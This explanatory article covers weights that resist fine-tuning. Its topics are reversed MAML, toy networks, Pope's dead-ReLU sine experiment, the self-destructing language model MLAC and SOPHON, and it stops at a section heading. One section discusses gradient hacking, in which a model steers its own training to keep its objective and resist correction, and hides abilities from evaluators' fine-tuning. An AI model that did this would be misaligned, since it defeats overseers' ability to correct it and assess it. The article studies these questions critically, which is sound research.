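# Models meta-trained to resist fine-tuning, and what they show about weights that gradient descent cannot easily change

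## What it means for weights to resist training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on new data. It takes far less computation than the original training and usually works, so one general language model can be the starting point for many specialized ones. Since 2021, several researchers have built networks on which fine-tuning fails. When gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from these networks' weights, it either fails to improve performance on a chosen task or ruins the network.

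Developers who publish a model's weights would like them to resist fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the safety training away, as Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Destructing Models*. But developers also use fine-tuning to correct and examine their own models. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers evaluators who fine-tune a model to bring out dangerous abilities that it may be hiding. If the weights resisted, the evaluators would underestimate those abilities and might release the model as a result.

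### Gradient descent and the loss surface

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A toy has two or three of them and a large language model has billions. To train the network, one first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope, works out the slopes again at the new place, and repeats. In symbols, with w for the weights and L for the loss, each step is

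w ← w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

The loss on a task can be pictured as a landscape, called the loss surface, where each point is a weight configuration (one complete setting of the weights) and the height is the loss at that point. Gradient descent moves downhill using only the slope at the current point. Each task has its own surface, because the loss depends on the examples. A point at the bottom of a valley for one task is usually on a hillside for another, and fine-tuning is the descent on the second surface from wherever the first descent stopped. A weight configuration is gradient-resistant for a task if gradient descent from that point makes little or no progress on the task within a stated limit on steps, data or computing. The limit matters because a model that doesn't learn a task in a hundred steps may still learn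 it with more.

The learning rate η affects whether gradient descent converges, as well as how fast. Suppose a single weight w has its best value at w* and a loss of s(w − w*)²/2, where s is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs. *On the stability of learning* (Vastola, 2026), which studies learning signals that arrive only occasionally, analyzes the same recurrence. The error shrinks steadily if ηs is below 1. If ηs is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots its target at each step but still gets closer to it. If ηs is above 2, the error grows with every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 removes a tenth of the error per step, while a curvature of 25 makes the error 50% larger. Gradient descent can therefore fail because the loss surface is too flat or because it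 is too sharply curved for the chosen learning rate.

### Searching for good starting points, and for bad ones

How would anyone find weights that resist training? Most of the known cases turn around a method built for the opposite purpose. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted starting weights from which a network learns a new task in a handful of steps. Their method, MAML, is a form of meta-learning, which treats whole learning tasks as the training examples. It has two nested loops. The inner loop is a simulated fine-tuning run: from the starting weights θ it takes one or more gradient steps on a sampled task and arrives at adapted weights θ′. With one step,

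θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

The outer loop then measures the loss at θ′ on fresh data from the same task. It adjusts θ, with a separate learning rate β, to minimise L(θ′) summed over tasks. Computing the exact gradient requires differentiating through the inner loop's gradient updates, because a small change in the starting weights alters where the inner loop ends up.

Finn and colleagues demonstrated the idea on sine waves. Each task was to fit one curve, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the outer loop simulated a single inner step on ten points. After this training, the network could fit a new curve from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it recovered the curve in the other half. A network given ordinary training on many such curves could not. Further steps kept improving the fit, though the outer loop had optimized only the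 result of the first. On MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs, the network had to tell five unfamiliar classes apart from one labelled picture of each. MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, against 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes how widely others took up this two-level design, in computer vision and reinforcement learning among other fields. Nothing in it obliges the outer loop to favour fast learning. Put a minus sign in front of L(θ′) and the same machinery looks for starting weights from which the inner loop ends badly. One more term is necessary, because the easiest way to make a network learn badly is to wreck it. The outer loop therefore minimises something like

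L_keep(θ) − L_block(θ′)

where the first part holds the network to the work that it should still do and the second rewards failure on the blocked task after simulated fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues used this reversal to make what they named self-destructing models. They picture the goal as a place in weight space from which the desired task is an easy descent, while for the harmful task the same place is a poor local optimum or a saddle point. At a local optimum the ground rises on every side although lower ground exists elsewhere. At a saddle point the slope is zero but the ground falls away in at least one direction.

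Meta-training a network to resist fine-tuning looks harder than meta-training it to learn quickly. A fast learner needs only one training path that lowers the loss, while a resistant network has to block every path somebody might try, including those with different step sizes, different data or longer runs than the inner loop simulated. So although MAML's sine networks kept improving past the simulated step, this is no reason to expect resistance to last beyond the steps simulated in meta-training.

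### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and computes y = a·b·x. Learning y = x requires ab = 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The slope of the loss is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b.

When a = b = 0, the loss is 0.5, far above its minimum, but both slopes are zero because each contains a factor of zero. These weights resist training perfectly, since gradient descent never changes them at any learning rate.

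Training now starts from a = b = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1. At first each weight grows by almost exactly 10% per step, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | a (and b) | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 24 | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 36 | 0.297 | 0.088 | 0.416 |
| 48 | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.120 |
| 59 | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.004 |
| 69 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.00005 |

The product passes 0.99 at step 69. By step 24 the loss has fallen by 2%, and someone who stopped there might have called the network untrainable. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the same two-weight model in continuous time, and its formula also gives 69 steps for these numbers. The paper describes the origin as an unstable fixed point, and long plateaus followed by sudden improvement as typical of such networks.

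Moving the start closer to zero adds little resistance. From a = b = 0.0001, a hundred times closer, training takes about 118 steps, and from a billionth it takes about 240. As long as ab is below 1, each step multiplies the sum a + b by a factor above 1 and the difference a − b by a factor below 1, so any sum other than zero grows until training succeeds. Given small steps, the only starts that fail are those with a = −b exactly, which converge to the origin. These starts form a line, which has no area, so a random start misses it with probability one. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives the mirror image, in which the product has to become −1 and every start with two equal positive weights converges to the origin.

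This also holds with many more than two weights. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start, with small enough steps, almost surely avoids strict saddle points, where the loss curves strictly downward in at least one direction. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) applies a result of this kind to linear networks in general. Neither theorem guarantees fast convergence, and *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) warns that almost-sure convergence need not be fast.

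Flatness can slow training far more in deeper networks, which is why the warning is needed. If we add a third weight, so that y = a·b·c·x, and start all three at 0.01, each weight grows by 0.1% in the first step instead of 10%, and training takes about 1,000 steps. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 100,000 steps, compared with 118 for the two-weight network. The origin is flatter because with three weights the curvature there is zero as well as the slope. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) states more generally that the saddle at zero is strict for linear networks with one hidden layer but not for deeper ones, and its test runs took longer to escape as depth grew. Shamir proves that in chains of single weights the number of steps can grow exponentially with depth, even from standard random starts, but adds that other choices, such as noisy updates or adaptive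 step sizes, might avoid the obstacle. Resistance from flatness can therefore last long enough to matter in practice, but it depends on the training method as well as the weights.

Steepness gives a second kind of resistance in the same toy model. When b = 0, the network outputs zero for every input whatever a is, so no test of its current behaviour could distinguish one setting of a from another or show which will resist training. With a = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it learns the task in about two dozen steps. With a = 10 and the same learning rate, the first step overshoots and raises the loss from 0.5 to 40.5, the second raises it to about 2,700, and training diverges. If the learning rate is cut to 0.01, the network with a = 10 reaches the exact answer in one step.

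An informal experiment suggests that real networks behave like the toy in at least one respect. A commenter under Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* described training a network to read handwritten digits correctly except for one deliberate error, something like reading a 3 as an 8. The training also drove the gradients on those digits to zero, in the hope that later fine-tuning could not correct the error. Fine-tuning corrected it anyway. The commenter was recalling the experiment a year and a half later and had not tried very hard, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the result is what one would expect if the gradient was zero only at a point.

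### Gradient hacking and four claims about resistant weights

Much of the interest in resistant weights comes from a worry that networks might resist training without being designed to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the word mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself performs optimization, and whose objective may differ from the loss it was trained on. A footnote raised the possibility that such a model might interfere with its own gradient. In a later post, Hubinger named this gradient hacking, meaning that a network influences its own gradient updates so that training preserves or promotes its objective. His example is a network that checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has, so every small change to the objective would increase the loss that gradient descent minimizes.

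Definitions of "gradient hacking" vary. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* applies the term when a model knows something about how training might go that the training algorithm does not use, and applies that knowledge to influence how training goes. Its author later called this broad sense "credit hacking" and kept "gradient hacking" for exploiting gradient descent itself. *Scheming AIs* (2023) favors the term "introspective goal-guarding" and calls for serious study of whether such methods could work at all.

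For a fixed task, the loss surface is fixed, and training changes only the network's position on it. *towards deconfusing gradient hacking* accordingly proposes to define gradient hackers as regions of weight space with a certain tendency under training. Part of the puzzle can then be investigated without any scheming network, by asking whether there are regions where gradient descent fails to train the network. Members of EleutherAI, a research group, tried in a long discussion to construct a gradient hacker by hand. According to EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, they produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In *meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope instead used an outer loop to search for one.

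Four claims are at stake, and they rise in strength.

1. Existence: some weight configurations are gradient-resistant for some task.
2. Selectivity: some of these configurations belong to networks that still do useful work and resist only chosen tasks.
3. Reachability: ordinary training, without an outer loop that looks for resistance, can arrive at such weights.
4. Self-placement: a network can bring itself to such weights through its own computation during training.

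The two-weight network already shows that weights can resist training, but it is a trivial example. At a = b = 0 it outputs only zeros and resists learning every nonzero multiple of x equally, so it is not evidence that resistance can be selective. A reversed outer loop can provide such evidence if the resistance survives fine-tuning that the loop did not simulate.

Whether ordinary training can produce weights that resist further training is a separate question. The theorems about saddle points are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because they concern random starting weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights an earlier run produced. If the two-weight network is first trained to output zero, with the common penalty on large weights, both weights shrink towards the origin, and later training on y = x begins on the plateau. The delay is short in this example. Whether ordinary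 training ever leaves a large network at a point where later training is much slower is an empirical question.

Self-placement, in which a network steers itself to resistant weights, is the most demanding case because ordinary training lacks information that the outer loop provides. An outer loop computes how a change in the current weights will alter the result of a fine-tuning run many steps later, while ordinary gradient descent computes only the slope of the current loss. The network would have to supply the missing information from whatever it had learned about its own training.

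## A small network that could not be taught a sine curve

In October 2021, Quintin Pope posted his search for weights that resist fine-tuning on the forum LessWrong, using a problem small enough to plot. An outer loop searched for starting weights that make a network output the constant 1, and that keep it doing so after an inner loop tries to train it on sin(x).

### The experiment

The network had four layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each layer computed weighted sums, applied batch normalization and passed the results through ReLUs. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

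Each outer cycle began by training the network on the sine for 70 to 120 steps, with 1,024 points per step, a learning rate of 0.01 and absolute error as the loss. The outer loss measured how far the network was from the constant 1, both before and after this training. It therefore rewarded the network for staying at 1 and did not directly reward it for doing badly on the sine, though no network can do both tasks well at once. Pope ran 100,000 cycles. The losses spiked into the hundreds of thousands before they settled, and he later found that a smaller outer learning rate helped.

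A randomly initialized network started bending towards the sine by step 10 and soon modelled it. The meta-trained network's output stayed flat through all 70 steps of retraining. Only the height of the line changed, from about 1.68 to about 1. Pope attributed this change to the final bias, a single number that the network adds to its output as its last step. The outer loop could not protect that number from the gradient, so it set the number too high at the start, and the inner loop then lowered it to the right value.

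### Finding the cause

Pope at first thought the network resisted training because its weights were so large. Some had grown beyond 100,000, and a step of 0.01 changes a weight that size by one part in ten million. He was uneasy that, as far as he could tell, nobody had thought of such a simple trick beforehand.

Hubinger objected in the comments that 70 steps are not many, and asked what would happen after 700, 7,000 or 70,000. He also expected that a penalty on large weights would weaken the trick, and that tuning the inner loop's settings would break it. Pope then retrained the network in several ways. One run lasted 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the original learning rate. Another used resilient backpropagation, an optimizer whose steps do not depend on the size of the gradient. A third added the penalty, which brought the weights back to roughly their normal range. The network did not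 learn the sine in any of these runs. The penalty run was the strongest evidence against Pope's explanation, because the network failed to learn even with weights of ordinary size. He withdrew the explanation and called the large weights incidental.

The commenter leogao, who had written up EleutherAI's discussion, suggested that the ReLUs were saturated, meaning they received only negative numbers and so output only zeros. The shift in a batch-normalization layer could cause this without any large weights, for instance with a scale of 0.00001 and a shift of −0.01. In a batch of 1,024 examples, no normalized value can exceed 32, so after scaling none exceeds 0.00032, and the shift makes them all negative. Pope checked the activations and found that the last layer before the output did produce only negative values, whatever the input, but he did not think changes to the batch-normalization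 layers were responsible.

The effect on training follows from the chain rule. Write the output as

y = v·ReLU(z) + c

where z stands for the values entering the last ReLUs, v for the output weights and c for the final bias. The slope for v contains the factor ReLU(z), which is zero. The slope for every earlier weight contains the slope of the ReLU, which is also zero when z is negative. Only c still receives a gradient.

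The reruns were therefore almost certain to fail. Multiplying a slope of zero by 10,000 still gives zero, and a zero slope gives resilient backpropagation no direction to follow. The penalty does move the weights, but if it shrinks a layer's weights and biases by the same percentage, a negative sum stays negative for any given input to that layer. Hubinger's advice about tuning made sense for a network with huge weights, but no learning rate helps when a layer's ReLUs are all saturated.

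Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, had already proved a general version for plain ReLU networks. They call a network dead if it outputs the same constant for every input. If a network is dead at the start, any gradient-based method can change only that constant, whatever the loss. With absolute error as the loss, the constant ends up at the median of the target function, which is 0 for a sine over whole periods.

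This also explains the drift. While the output is above 1, it is higher than every point of the sine, so each step lowers c by exactly the learning rate, and 70 steps take c from 1.68 to 0.98. The rest of the calculation assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over whole periods.

| Step | Output | Average error on the sine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 120 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
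| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The error falls by about 60% while the network learns nothing about the shape of the curve, so someone watching only the loss would have thought it was making progress. The network doesn't keep its original function either. The outer loop had found a starting height from which the output passes through 1 at about the time the shorter inner runs stopped, and longer training at the same learning rate should lower it to 0. The failure to learn the sine lasted far beyond the simulated steps, but the constant 1 was preserved only for about the length of the simulated runs.

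### How sturdy and how rare a dead layer is

In the two-weight network, the starting weights that resist training form a line, and almost any small change to them lets training proceed. In a dead layer, by contrast, clearly negative inputs to the ReLUs stay negative after any small change to the weights, so the weight configurations that resist training fill a region with volume. The theorems that gradient descent avoids strict saddle points don't apply here, because they require a direction in which the loss curves downward, and in this region the loss is flat in every direction except that of the final bias.

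Single dead units are less of a problem. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), ReLUs often become inactive during training but rarely stay so throughout. As long as other units in the layer are active, gradient still reaches the earlier layers, and changes there alter the inactive unit's inputs, which can reactivate it. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentative from permanent death and show that training can succeed only if few enough units are permanently dead. When a whole layer dies, gradient no longer reaches the earlier layers through it, so its units cannot recover this way. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) points out that one dead layer is enough to kill the network. That holds for networks like Pope's, in which all information has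 to pass through every layer. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer, so a dead layer does not cut off the layers before it.

Narrow, deep networks can be dead from the start even without an outer loop. Lu and colleagues trained a ten-layer network, two units wide, to fit |x|, a function it can represent exactly. In more than 90% of 1,000 runs, it collapsed to a constant. This quickly becomes unlikely as width increases. For a plain network with Pope's layer sizes, their bound puts the chance of a dead random start at most at about one in nine billion billion. Batch normalization makes it even less likely, because with its usual initial settings it centres each unit's values on zero, so they cannot all be negative. Pope's outer loop therefore found weights that random initialization would practically never produce.

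The state itself was already known, however. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) had shown that maliciously rearranging a network's starting weights can switch off its units and make training impossible. In the post Pope linked to, EleutherAI had also listed a similar method of protecting part of a network, which is to multiply that part's output by zero so that no gradient reaches it. EleutherAI dismissed this as pretty useless because the protected part can then no longer affect anything. Pope's worry that nobody had foreseen the trick was about the huge weights, but the outer loop had actually found something much closer to an idea people had already considered and set aside.

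### Frozen or selectively resistant

Another commenter, gwern, asked whether the network could still learn any other function or was frozen. Judging from the mechanism, it can learn any constant function but nothing else. If it is trained to output 5, the final bias will move to 5, but it can't learn a cosine or a sloping line any more than it can learn the sine.

A frozen network fails on almost every new task because the gradient no longer reaches the weights that would have to change. A selectively resistant network would still perform its original task and learn some new tasks at a normal pace, but fail to learn the chosen one. Only a selectively resistant network would be of much use to a developer who wants to publish a model that people can adapt to harmless purposes. Pope's network is frozen apart from one number. It also wouldn't hinder someone who wanted a network that produces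 a sine curve, since a freshly initialized network of the same size learns one within 70 steps.

leogao thought that saturated ReLUs could never do better than this. A ReLU either passes information on, in which case gradient flows back through it, or it blocks both. It can therefore protect only those parts of a network that contribute nothing to the output during training. Sigmoid units, which level off at two different values instead of one, could each transmit a single bit while saturated, but leogao added that nobody uses such units any more.

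The experiment is a weak test of selectivity because the function Pope chose to preserve was a constant. A dead network outputs a constant anyway, so the outer loop could switch off a whole layer without harming the behaviour it had to keep. leogao asked for a version with two functions that both vary, such as a sine and a cosine. Pope began a version with the roles reversed, in which the network first models the sine and then has to resist being retrained to output 1. That would have been a much harder test, because the network needs active units to compute a sine, and active units receive gradient. A constant is also about the easiest function to teach by gradient descent, since shrinking the output weights and adjusting the bias is enough. A later commenter, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, asked for the results, but Pope posted none in that discussion, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

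Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, required more of a gradient hacker than failure to learn. The network had to compute its own gradient internally. Its weights had to be worse than the best available, yet training had to return to them after any small enough nudge. When someone offered a network with every weight at zero, Larsen replied that training would not bring it back to zero after a nudge. Pope's network fails this test for a similar reason. If a weight in the dead layer is nudged, it stays at its new value because no gradient moves it back.

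Training does, however, pull the network's constant output back to the same value after any nudge. Stephen Fowler, commenting on the challenge, argued that the definition should concern the function a network computes, not its exact weights. Pope's network comes closer to meeting that standard, but it contains nothing that computes a gradient, and it returns to an output of 0 instead of the 1 it was supposed to keep.

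Pope's experiment is good evidence that gradient-resistant weights exist. It is somewhat better evidence than the two-weight network, because the resistance lasted for 10,000 steps and should also withstand small disturbances. The experiment doesn't show whether the resistance is selective, and it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training could reach such weights, since it took an outer loop to find them.

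Pope wondered whether a mesa-optimizer might protect its own weights, or those of another part of the network, by inflating them. Since the size of the weights no longer explains the resistance to training, the equivalent strategy would be for a subnetwork to push the inputs to the ReLUs it works through below zero. Gradient descent could not change the subnetwork while those inputs stayed negative, but the subnetwork would also have no influence on the output.

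## The first self-destructing language model

Pope's outer loop could switch off a whole layer because it only had to preserve a constant. Henderson and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2022, set a harder objective. Their small language model had to keep sorting biographies by profession, but was meant to resist being fine-tuned to recognize the gender of the person described. A network with a dead layer can't sort anything, so this outer loop needed a different solution.

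### Random weights as the yardstick

Henderson and colleagues call the problem task blocking. The aim is to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Demanding more makes little sense, because anyone can train a new network. Task blocking therefore succeeds if the model is no better a starting point for the harmful task than random weights and still does the work its developer released it for.

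The adversary's costs come in two kinds, data and computing. For data, the measure is

E(θ, n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

where θ stands for the model's weights, θᵣ for random weights and Dₙ for n labelled examples of the harmful task. f is one way of fine-tuning, and M scores the result. Each maximum is taken over all the fine-tuning procedures that the adversary can afford to try. In words, the formula asks how much better an adversary with n examples can do by starting from this model than by starting from nothing, with the same number of attempts at each. If the best attempt from the model reaches 80% and the best from random weights reaches 60%, the model is worth 20 points to the adversary. Henderson and colleagues average this gap over several values of n, and a perfectly blocked model would bring it down to zero or below.

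Their second measure is how much computation the model saves in reaching a fixed score. They defined this measure but left its study to later work.

The gap can fall below zero only if the adversary's list of procedures leaves out throwing the weights away and starting over. If the list includes that option, the first maximum is at least as large as the second. A negative gap thus means that the listed procedures got stuck where a fresh network would have learned, which is the kind of gradient resistance Pope found. A gap of zero may be good enough for a developer who publishes weights, but it is much weaker evidence that gradient descent can't change certain weights. A model that has merely lost everything relevant to the harmful task also scores zero, and it then learns the task as easily as any fresh network does.

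### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

The training method is called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and small output layers called heads, which turn those numbers into an answer. One head predicts the profession, and a second, which serves as the adversary, predicts gender. Each step of the outer loop goes as follows.

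1. MLAC draws a fine-tuning procedure at random and runs K steps of it on gender examples, starting from the current feature extractor and gender head.
2. After each of these steps it measures the gender loss on a separate batch, and it averages the K results.
3. It measures the profession loss of the network as it was before the simulated fine-tuning.
4. It moves the feature extractor's starting weights so as to lower the profession loss minus the average gender loss.
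5. It moves the gender head's starting weights, and the learning rate of the simulated run, the opposite way, so that the next simulated adversary does better. The profession head gets ordinary training.

The fourth step is the reversed version of MAML, and the fifth keeps the adversary from being too weak. With a fixed learning rate, the outer loop might find weights that resist only that rate, like the steep starting point in the two-weight network. MLAC makes this much less likely by training the learning rate and the head along with everything else.

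The gender task has only two labels, which creates another loophole. Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 5% on every biography. Its loss is 3.0, far above the 0.69 of a network that always answers 50–50, so an outer loop that selects for high loss will favor it. But this network still contains all the information the adversary wants, since swapping its two answers makes it right every time. Henderson and colleagues therefore calibrate the network before measuring the loss, by finding the best linear correction to its outputs. The correction can swap the labels, which reduces the first network's loss to 0.05 or less, while the 50–50 network stays at 0.69 if both genders are equally common. The outer loop now gets the highest loss by making the network unable to tell the genders apart. In practice, calibration improved the blocking only modestly.

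### The experiment on biographies

Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of the language model BERT with about four million weights, and Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. In the original texts, even a randomly initialized network learned to recognize gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pre-trained model had hardly any advantage to lose. The researchers made the task harder by replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their".

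They ran MLAC for 50,000 steps and then fine-tuned the resulting model as an adversary would. For each amount of data, they made 50 fine-tuning attempts, using a search program to choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. They repeated the search with six random seeds and different subsets of the data. They also let the adversary choose settings using the full evaluation set, an advantage that a real adversary with little data wouldn't have.

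The blocked model did almost exactly as well on gender as a randomly initialized one, at every amount of data. Adversarial censoring, an older method equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no calibration, trains features so that a head cannot predict gender from them. It made no visible difference after fine-tuning, so the weights evidently still held enough information for fine-tuning to recover gender. MLAC reached near-random performance with 16 simulated steps, although the adversary's runs lasted up to 1,000 steps.

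The blocking lasted about sixty times longer than the runs the outer loop had simulated. This is less surprising if MLAC works by removing the model's head start on the harmful task. With the useful information gone, extra steps have nothing to recover, and the network can learn only a limited amount from a few examples. Henderson and colleagues describe the method's purpose in one place as eliminating useful information about the harmful task, and in another as putting the network at a poor local optimum or saddle point. The result fits the first description reasonably well. A poor optimum or saddle point should have made the blocked model learn worse than a randomly initialized one, but it learned about equally well. Although the model is called "self-destructing", fine-tuning doesn't destroy anything in it. Models that collapse when fine-tuned came later.

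When fine-tuned on professions with few examples, the blocked model did better than either BERT-tiny or a random network. In a graph caption, Henderson and colleagues take this as evidence that "there exists a blocked initialization" from which the desired task is easy to learn. They concede that the comparison favours MLAC, whose outer loop had already trained on professions.

That is more than Pope's network could do, but two tasks are very few for a claim about selectivity. If MLAC had erased most of what BERT-tiny learned in pre-training and then taught it professions afresh, both graphs could look as they do, and the model would be able to do little besides classify professions. Testing the blocked model on a third, harmless task would have helped settle this. Henderson and colleagues left that to future work, along with larger models, related datasets and stronger adversaries.

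They also admit that an adversary could recover the harmful task by resetting parts of the network, but they reply that this throws away some of the expensive pre-training. The strength of that reply depends on how much of the network the adversary would have to reset, which they didn't measure. If only a small part of the weights blocks the harmful task, resetting it would lose little of the pre-training.

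### SOPHON and images

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. It doesn't cite Henderson and colleagues, but it sets the same standard that fine-tuning on the restricted data should take about as many resources as training from scratch, or more. It is named after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technological progress on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

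SOPHON alternates between two kinds of update. The first simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, sometimes after resetting the last layer. It adds up the error after every step and changes the starting weights to make the simulated runs fail. The second is ordinary training on the original task. To save computation, Deng and colleagues use an approximation instead of differentiating through the whole simulated run, as the exact form of MAML does.

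Much of their work went into keeping the outer loop stable. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the right label. The usual loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the right label's score has size 1 − p. If the outer loop maximizes this loss, the slope is steepest when the network is already failing (0.99 when p is 0.01), and the loss has no upper limit. In their trials, the values overflowed or fluctuated. They instead had the outer loop minimize −ln(1 − p), whose slope has size p and so shrinks as the network gets worse. A second option trains the classifier to give every label the same probability. This needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification task on the restricted pictures, while the first option suppresses only one. For diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a picture, the outer loop rewards predicting no noise. The two replacement losses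 for classifiers caused no instability in more than 200 runs.

The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights. Deng and colleagues first trained it on ImageNette, which has photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and then tried to block fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. One epoch of fine-tuning was 250 steps.

| Starting weights | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
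|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.1% | 59.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| Original model | 42.8% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| SOPHON model | 10.0% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 15.2% |

Accuracy on the original ImageNette task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. With four other kinds of network, the protected models ended with between 12% and 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. A diffusion model meant to resist learning faces had an error of 0.705 after 20 epochs, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch, though the protected model's error was still falling.

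These results go beyond those of Henderson and colleagues because the protected classifier learned far worse than a random network. It was gradient-resistant in the full sense within 5,000 steps and for these fine-tuning methods.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the protected model scored 7.8% before fine-tuning, 19.6% after one epoch and still 19.6% after twenty. In the SVHN test set, 7.8% of the pictures show a seven and 19.6% show a one, the most common digit. The model was almost certainly giving the same answer to every picture, first "seven" and then "one". Its accuracy also matched the share of ones through most of the run on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent had found only the best constant answer, as it did with Pope's network. Unlike Pope's network, which gave a constant for every input, this model still classified ImageNette pictures with 97.8%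 accuracy.

Some of the CIFAR-10 runs differed, with accuracy at around 1% for a time, a tenth of what guessing would give. A classifier can't be wrong that reliably unless its outputs depend on the right answer. This resembles the leak that MLAC's calibration is meant to prevent. SOPHON has no such step, and its substitute loss rewards giving the right label a probability near zero.

### How long SOPHON's resistance lasted

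With three of the five optimizers Deng and colleagues tried, accuracy began to climb towards the end of the 20 epochs. With one of them, it was still 10% after ten epochs, then 23% after fifteen and 50% after twenty. The researchers extended the runs for all three by 30 epochs. Two finished at about 76% and 79%, well above the roughly 64% reached by training from scratch with the same optimizers. The third averaged 50% with a very wide spread, so accuracy seems to have climbed in some runs and not in others.

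SOPHON failed the from-scratch test for data in these longer runs, because the protected model ended up learning more from the same examples than a fresh one did. SOPHON did better on computing, since Deng and colleagues put the adversary's effort at 40 to 50 epochs, against three or four for training from scratch. They describe the adversary's result as only slightly better than training from scratch, which understates the advantage of 10 to 13 points in their own figures.

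They had designed SOPHON to trap the network in a local optimum that is hard to escape, but the longer runs look more like the plateau in the two-weight network, where the loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why plateaus matter. Much of the work on resistant models, now often called immunization, tries to raise the condition number, the ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature of the loss surface. A high ratio slows gradient descent because steps short enough for the steep directions are too short for the gentle ones. The paper shows that a high ratio isn't sufficient, since the harmful loss can still fall quickly if the gradient near the released weights is large.

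SOPHON did worse in an independent test. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods for keeping a classifier's ability from carrying over to chosen data. SOPHON was the only one designed to withstand fine-tuning on the blocked data. On two photograph collections, CIFAR and STL, its accuracy on the blocked collection rose from 24.8% before such fine-tuning to as high as 72.9% afterwards, the worst result of the five. An ordinary classifier, with no protection and no fine-tuning, scored 65.7%. SOPHON also reduced accuracy on the permitted collection to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary classifier. Hong and colleagues write that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training epochs and may still fail against fine-tuning it hasn't simulated.

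Hong and colleagues' test differs from the original one in ways that probably hurt SOPHON. Their two collections have the same classes, so the network has to recognize dogs in one but not the other, and most features that serve the permitted task also serve the blocked one. ImageNette and CIFAR-10 overlap much less. SOPHON's block was also incomplete before fine-tuning, when three of the other methods held the blocked accuracy near 10% and the fourth near 11%. Because Hong and colleagues give no figure for training from scratch, we can't tell whether SOPHON failed its own test, but their result does show that resistance found for one pair of datasets can be nearly worthless for another.

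Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods, mostly on image models, and found that they overfit to the simulated attacker. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one. Neither MLAC nor SOPHON transferred well to a large language model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), an adapted MLAC gave uneven resistance and reduced the model's general ability, and an adapted SOPHON never produced a usable model.

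## Tamper-resistant safeguards in an eight-billion-parameter model

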